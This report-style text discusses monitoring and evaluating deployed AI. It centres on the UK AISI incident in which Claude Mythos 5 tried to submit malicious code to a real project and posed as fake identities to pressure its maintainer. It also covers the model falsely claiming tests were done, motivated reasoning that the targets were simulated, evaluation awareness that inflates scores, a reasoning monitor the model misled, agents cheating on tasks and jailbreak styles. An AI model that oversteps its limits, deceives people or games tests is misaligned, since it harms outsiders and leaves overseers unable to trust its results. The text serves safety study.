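Companies can collect new evidence by monitoring a system in use. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, examined what makes this difficult. Their report, NIST AI 800-4, draws on 87 papers and on three workshops held in 2025 by NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It describes five kinds of obstacle that affect all monitoring:

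- Methods: there are no trusted standards, the right measures depend on the use, and monitoring may invade people's privacy.
- Visibility: developers often don't know how customers use their models, customers can't see inside the models, and there is no settled way to share reports of incidents.
- Pace: products change quickly, and human reviewers can't keep up as the number of users grows.
- Incentives: companies are under pressure to release products fast and gain little from publishing their failures.
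- Resources: computing, reviewers and qualified staff are expensive.

One workshop participant asked how to monitor sycophancy, which the participant called a "dark design pattern". User feedback is a poor guide to it because flattered users are usually happy, and another participant expected only unhappy users to answer pop-up surveys. Reviewers could read conversations instead, but the most important ones are often the most private. Monitoring also requires a baseline and a threshold for action, and participants were unsure how to set either. In addition, some models behave differently when they recognise a test.

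Rao and colleagues list what practitioners and researchers find difficult, but they don't measure how common each obstacle is or recommend a method. They leave open who should monitor a system and how often. When NIST released the report in March 2026, it invited comments on these questions.

Some developers already monitor their models on a large scale. OpenAI checks for misaligned behaviour whenever GPT-6 Astra uses software tools in its public products, at "significant compute cost". These checks might not cover an ordinary conversation about a business idea, because the model may not use any tools.

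### What NIST's proof establishes

On 9 June 2026, NIST announced a mathematical proof that it presented as a reason to keep testing AI systems after release. According to NIST, the proof shows that no finite set of guardrails (the rules and filters that block forbidden requests) is "universally robust against adversarial prompts". Apostol Vassilev of NIST released a preprint in 2025, and *IEEE Security & Privacy* published the paper, Vassilev (2026), *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, in May 2026.

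The theorem is narrower than the announcement. *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025) starts with an ideal system that accepts prompts of any length and has unlimited computing power. Its policy blocks infinitely many prompts, because anyone can make a blocked prompt longer by adding harmless text. A "checker" is a program that accepts a statement only if it is true and comes with a proof that the program can verify. The theorem is that for every checker, there is a true statement it can never verify.

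The proof adapts a version of Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem:

1. Take the statement "every program that outputs prompt x is longer than n bits". Only finitely many programs have n bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one prompt. Since there are infinitely many blocked prompts, the statement must be true of some of them.
2. Suppose the checker could verify the statement for one of these prompts. Someone could then write a program that searches through all blocked prompts and all possible proofs, and outputs the first prompt for which the checker accepts a proof.
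3. This program consists of fixed instructions plus the number n, which takes only about log₂ n bits to write. If n is a million, that is about 20 bits. With 10,000 bits of instructions, the program would have about 10,020 bits, far fewer than a million.
4. A program shorter than n bits would therefore output x, which contradicts the statement that the checker had verified. So for large n, the checker can't verify any of these statements, although some are true.

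The statement that the checker can't verify is about the length of computer programs, not about whether a prompt is harmful. The program in step 2 works only if it can already list the blocked prompts. The theorem therefore doesn't prove by itself that a harmful prompt will get through. For example, a chatbot that refused every prompt would meet all the theorem's assumptions, but no attack on it could succeed.

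Vassilev also gives a version for real systems, which limit the length of prompts. The proof has two cases. In the first, programs of n bits or fewer can output every blocked prompt. The statement is then false for every blocked prompt, and the checker is right not to accept it, so this case provides no example of a truth that the checker can't verify. The result therefore depends on the second case, in which the policy blocks at least one prompt that no such program can output.

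The broader conclusion that guardrails will always have gaps is still reasonable, but it rests more on experience and on the number of possible prompts. Vassilev describes attackers who hid forbidden requests in poems, role play and pictures made of text characters. Nobody can test every prompt in advance, because a model with a vocabulary of 100,000 text units has 10⁵⁰⁰ possible prompts of just 100 units.

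The proof gives no method of attack and no failure rate, so a company can't use it to tell whether one prompt in ten or one in a trillion would defeat its guardrails. It also concerns deliberate attacks, whereas GPT-4o flattered people who were using it normally.

Vassilev recommends that companies keep searching for prompts that get past their guardrails, update the guardrails to block them, and prepare to limit the damage and recover quickly. The aim is to make attacks require more resources than attackers have. Preparing for a quick recovery also helps with accidental faults. OpenAI could replace the sycophantic GPT-4o in about a day because it still had the previous version, and a new system prompt reduced the harm in the meantime.

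## Claude Mythos 5 in a UK government test

OpenAI's release checks for GPT-4o did not measure sycophancy, which later appeared in the model. Anthropic did test Claude Mythos 5 for reckless and dishonest behaviour before release, and reported finding some of both in June 2026. Seven weeks later, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, found that the model had tried to get malicious code into a real open-source software project during a test of its hacking skills. The model had also created fake identities to pressure the project's maintainer, who decides which changes to accept.

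Nobody had told the model to deceive anyone. UK AISI and Anthropic each investigated what happened, and readers can compare their findings with what Anthropic had published about the model beforehand.

### What Anthropic reported before the test

A system card is the report a developer publishes with a model, describing its tests, risks and safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card*, dated 9 June 2026, covers Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which are the same model with different safeguards. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with extra protections against misuse in areas such as hacking and biology. It gave Mythos 5, without those protections, to a small number of trusted partners.

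Part of the card covers alignment, or whether a model reliably acts as its developer intends. Anthropic judged Mythos 5 to be about as aligned as its earlier model Opus 4.8, and better aligned than models from other developers. It rated the overall alignment risk "very low". It also disclosed that Mythos 5 sometimes took "reckless or destructive actions in service of a user's goals", and that the model's internal activity indicated it was aware of overstepping at the time.

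Anthropic's honesty tests covered invented facts, lies about identity and inaccurate summaries of code, among other things. Anthropic also gave examples from its staff's use of the model. In one, Mythos 5 said it had tested some work from end to end when it had not. In another, it tried to claim that a human had written its code, to avoid a second review. Later, in July, it again posed as a human to get code accepted, but this time the code was malicious and the reviewer was a stranger.

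The card also reported that the model showed significant evaluation awareness (recognition that it is being tested), which it did not always put into words.

### The July incident

According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute ran one hacking challenge 122 times across seven models. Each model had to find a protected piece of data in a simulated network. UK AISI left internet access on and switched off the developers' cyber safeguards to measure the most the models could do. It had not told the models to stay off the internet or to avoid deceiving people.

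A model took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations in 10 of the runs. Nine of the 43 Mythos 5 runs did so, as Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms, as did one of the 35 runs of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The maintainer refused the malicious code. UK AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but acknowledged that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on people being vigilant.

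Mythos 5 overstepped in nine of 43 runs (21%), but this is a poor estimate of how often it would do so elsewhere. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the model to conclude that no permitted solution existed, which may have pushed it towards forbidden ones. The mistake can't be the whole explanation, because the model also overstepped in runs where the instructions were correct. The runs were not independent either, since one agent left public messages that later agents found and used.

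The public also could not use the model in this configuration. Anthropic said that Fable 5's safeguards would have flagged the behaviour immediately, according to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026). Anthropic still called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

### What changed when the model learned that its target was real

In its written reasoning, the text in which a model works through a task before acting, Mythos 5 had described the people it targeted as "personas" belonging to the test. If it had simply been mistaken, better information should have stopped it. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested this at UK AISI by replaying the incident:

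1. On long tasks, a model periodically condenses its work so far into a summary and continues from that. The researchers took such a summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code.
2. They replaced misleading words such as "persona", then added up to 16 clarifications suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test.
3. They let the model continue from the edited summary. Another model, Anthropic's Opus 5, made up realistic results for its actions, so nothing reached the internet.
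4. Separately, they asked the model whether continuing would harm a real person and whether it was within the scope of the task.

They ran the replay 25 times at each of nine levels, from no clarifications to 16. The clarifications did not lower the attack rate, and even with all 16, Mythos 5 continued the attack in every run. But with about four clarifications, it began to say more often than not, when asked directly, that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person.

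The researchers then added a section to the summary that explicitly told the model not to attack, but it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. With so few runs, the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 31%. An operator would normally put such an order in the main instructions, where a model might follow it more reliably.

These results show that question-based tests can mislead. An evaluator who described the situation to Mythos 5 and asked whether the attack was acceptable would often have got the right answer, and could have given a good score to a model that went on to attack anyway.

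Other models showed a similar gap between answers and actions. Of the seven models in the main comparison, only Anthropic's Opus 5.5 did not continue the attack. The size of the gap depended on what the researchers asked. When they asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear gap in just three models: Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

### Why Anthropic's replays gave a different number

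Anthropic's own replays seem at first to contradict UK AISI's. Bot Mutiny reports that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of replays from early points in the run. The share fell to 13% when Anthropic inserted a worry about hurting real people into the model's earlier text.

Replays that started in the middle of the attack or later gave results much closer to UK AISI's. Mythos 5 stopped on its own in 2% of them, and in 5% when Anthropic edited the transcript to show that the developers were real. Anthropic suggested that "momentum" builds up once an attack is under way. UK AISI's results are consistent with this explanation, because its replays began when the model was about to submit the code.

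But the edits differed in content as well as timing. Anthropic's early edits put a concern about harm into the model's own reasoning, while its later edits supplied facts about the target. The model may respond more to its own stated concerns than to facts, regardless of timing. Making the same edit at both points would help to show whether timing or content explains the results.

Järviniemi and colleagues also examined the reasons Mythos 5 gave for saying the maintainer was simulated. They identified 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument, all favouring the conclusion that let the attack go ahead. For instance, the model treated signs that the maintainer used AI coding tools as evidence that the maintainer was an AI. It also argued that no proper test would allow an attack on a stranger, so this stranger had to be part of the test. That argument assumes the attack was allowed.

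The researchers call this "motivated reasoning". Less capable Claude models made fewer such arguments, so a lack of ability doesn't explain it. The researchers suspect that training rewarded models for completing tasks even when their reasoning was bad, but they lacked the information about training needed to check this.

### How the newer models scored

To find out whether the incident was a freak event, UK AISI built 100 simulated hacking challenges and counted how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the task. It also noted the main reason models gave when they did not go that far:

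| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for not doing so |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
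| Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 both scored 0%, but for different reasons. Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned that an attack would be wrong or outside its task, whereas GPT-5.5 mostly reasoned that it wouldn't work. A more capable model that reasoned like GPT-5.5 might have attacked. The 8% for Opus 4.8 may be too low, because the model ran out of space for its reasoning in 153 of 200 runs. Opus 5 classified all the results, including its own.

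Anthropic's models improved greatly after Mythos 5, but the newer ones also wrote much more often that they might be in an alignment test. Mythos 5 did so in only 2% of runs.

### Why a better score is ambiguous

A model may behave well in a test because it would behave well anywhere, or because it has recognised the test. Let a be the share of runs in which a model recognises the test, r₁ its rate of harmful action in those runs, and r₀ its rate in the others. Then:

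measured rate = a × r₁ + (1 − a) × r₀

People who use the model for real work mostly need to know r₀. Suppose an old model never recognises the test and attacks in 60% of runs. A new model recognises the test in 90% of runs and never attacks in those, but attacks in 60% of the rest. Its measured rate is 6%, a tenth of the old model's, although it is just as dangerous as the old model when it doesn't suspect a test.

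Even a perfect score can be weak evidence. If the runs are independent, no attacks in 300 runs would normally rule out an attack rate above 1%, with 95% confidence. But if the model recognised 285 of those runs as tests, only the other 15 would be evidence about r₀, and no attacks in 15 runs rules out only rates above about 18%. The true value of a is also hard to know. When UK AISI asked Mythos 5 afterwards what the exercise was for, the model identified it as an alignment test 45% of the time, far more often than it had mentioned that possibility while working.

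These results don't show that the newer models behave well only when they suspect a test. Anthropic found that more alignment training reduced biased reasoning in a separate evaluation, which is some evidence of a real improvement. Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell how much of the fall in attacks came from better alignment and how much from greater awareness of being tested.

A model that believes its surroundings are simulated may instead get an inflated score, because it may do things in a simulation that it would not do to real people. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that the results of its actions were fabricated, so its 32% may be too high. UK AISI reported in *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) that it ran this evaluation before the model's public release.

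It would still be a mistake to dismiss bad behaviour whenever a model writes that nothing is real. Mythos 5 wrote this about real people. Järviniemi and colleagues report that OpenAI found similar statements in 0.76% of its staff's ordinary use of a model. They advise evaluators to treat harmful actions as important evidence even in simulations.

Researchers can estimate the effect of awareness of being tested by suppressing the internal activity associated with it and running the same test again. Anthropic's card for Mythos 5 includes such experiments. For the later Mythos 5.2, Anthropic reported that this awareness had shaped a concrete choice in 43% of the transcripts from its automated audit, up from 32% for Opus 5. cheema (2026) objected in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company gave little or no estimate of how those choices changed. Without such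 an estimate, readers can't work out r₀ from the published scores.

### The system card as evidence

The incident is consistent with Anthropic's earlier disclosure that the model sometimes took reckless actions. A failed attack on one software project also does not refute the "very low" rating, which was for the risk of catastrophic harm.

The test results give less support to the comparisons with other models. In UK AISI's simulations, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code far more often than Opus 4.8, which Anthropic had called roughly comparable to it, and more often than any of the three OpenAI models. Anthropic's comparison covered many kinds of behaviour, so readers could not have learned from it that Mythos 5 would be an outlier on difficult hacking tasks.

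In September, Anthropic assessed four other incidents in which Claude models had broken into real systems during tests. It wrote that it had described milder forms of the behaviour in earlier system cards, but that its checks before release "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". It had never run a hacking exercise with no permitted solution and mixed signals about whether it was real, but has since added one. After the UK incident, Anthropic said it had not previously seen a model aim this kind of social engineering at real people, even in its internal tests.

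Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September, raised the rating of alignment risk from "very low" to "low". The company attributed the change to greater uncertainty after the incidents. A rating is more useful if it changes in response to contrary evidence, but "low" and "very low" are too vague for an outsider to check.

Anthropic also withdrew its first explanation of the other incidents. In July it had said that Claude attacked real targets because it believed they were simulated. By September it regretted making such strong claims based solely on what the model had written. An Anthropic monitor that reads the model's written reasoning would have missed the most serious of the four incidents, because Mythos 5's argument that it was in a simulation misled the monitor.

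The size of the improvement since Mythos 5 depends heavily on the test. When Anthropic recreated one of its own incidents, Mythos 5 took severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, and Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 behaved in similar ways in roughly 30%. In UK AISI's testing, the figures were 1% for Opus 5 and 0.3% for Mythos 5.1. A developer could truthfully publish either set of results, so it needs to describe the test scenario alongside the rate.

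### Cheating rates in Gray Swan's tracker

Gray Swan, a security company, launched a public record of its own safety tests in December 2026, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. One measure is how often AI agents cheat on a task, across 25 scenarios:

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
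| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

One company ran the same scenarios on every model, so the figures are easier to compare than results from different developers' system cards. A developer's name is a poor guide to a model's score, since Google's two models are nearly 55 points apart.

Small differences between scores are less meaningful because there were only 25 scenarios. If Gray Swan ran each scenario equally often, a model that always cheated in one and never in the others would score 4%, so a single scenario could account for the gap between GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2. A score of 62.8%, however, would require cheating in at least 16 scenarios.

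Cheating on a task also differs from attacking someone outside it. The model with the lowest cheating rate is a later version of GPT-6 Astra, which had the second-highest attack rate in UK AISI's simulations. OpenAI may have fixed the problem between versions, or the two tests may measure different tendencies. Any low cheating rate may also reflect evaluation awareness, unless Gray Swan can show that the model did not recognise the scenarios as tests.

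### Evaluators with access inside the companies

An outside evaluator usually sees only what a model does in the evaluator's own tests. To explain an incident, the evaluator may also need access to the developer's records and the people who trained the model. Anthropic gave METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access to transcripts and employees for an initial eight weeks after the incidents in Anthropic's own tests. UK AISI is also sharing its transcripts with METR.

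In October 2026 Anthropic went further and gave six METR staff access similar to an employee's. It compared them to the examiners whom regulators place inside banks. In *An update on independent evaluators*, Anthropic said that it can't veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

OpenAI followed in November with agreements for four embedded assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, they publish independently, but the company can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

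These evaluators can examine how a model behaves, whereas an ISO/IEC 42001 auditor examines how the company manages its work. However, limits on what evaluators can publish, and when, can make their reports less useful. A redaction could remove the detail that readers need to judge a finding, so a report should at least state where the redactions are and what kind of information they cover. A report held back for three months might describe a model that Anthropic has already replaced, because the company published the card for Mythos 5.1 only 12 weeks after the one for Mythos 5.

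### Safety cases for language models

OpenAI has also introduced safety cases, the kind of structured argument that Waymo maintains for its cars. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), a model must pass one review before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before release.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) has a similar form. Its section on misalignment makes eight claims, including that expected harm from known misalignment is low and that severe and pervasive undiscovered misalignment is very unlikely. Four smaller claims support the one about undiscovered misalignment, and one of these relies on Anthropic's alignment assessment. The company lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes.

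This structure makes it easier to see which claims an incident affects. The July attack bears directly on the claim about known misalignment, because the model was already known to be reckless but proved more reckless than expected. Evaluation awareness makes good test results weaker evidence for the claim about undiscovered misalignment. A critic can challenge either claim without rejecting the whole report.

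A developer can also rely less on the model's good behaviour. UK AISI now requires its staff to justify internet access for each evaluation, and is adding monitoring that can block forbidden actions as they happen. Such barriers are easier to test than the model's behaviour, because the tester can assume that the model will try to get past them. For example, OpenAI reports that it can stop a training or evaluation job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt, and an outsider could check this by timing it.

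Cutting off internet access is practical in a test, but many customers buy agents to send emails, make purchases or change software. For those uses, a safety case still needs evidence about what the model does when it can reach real people.
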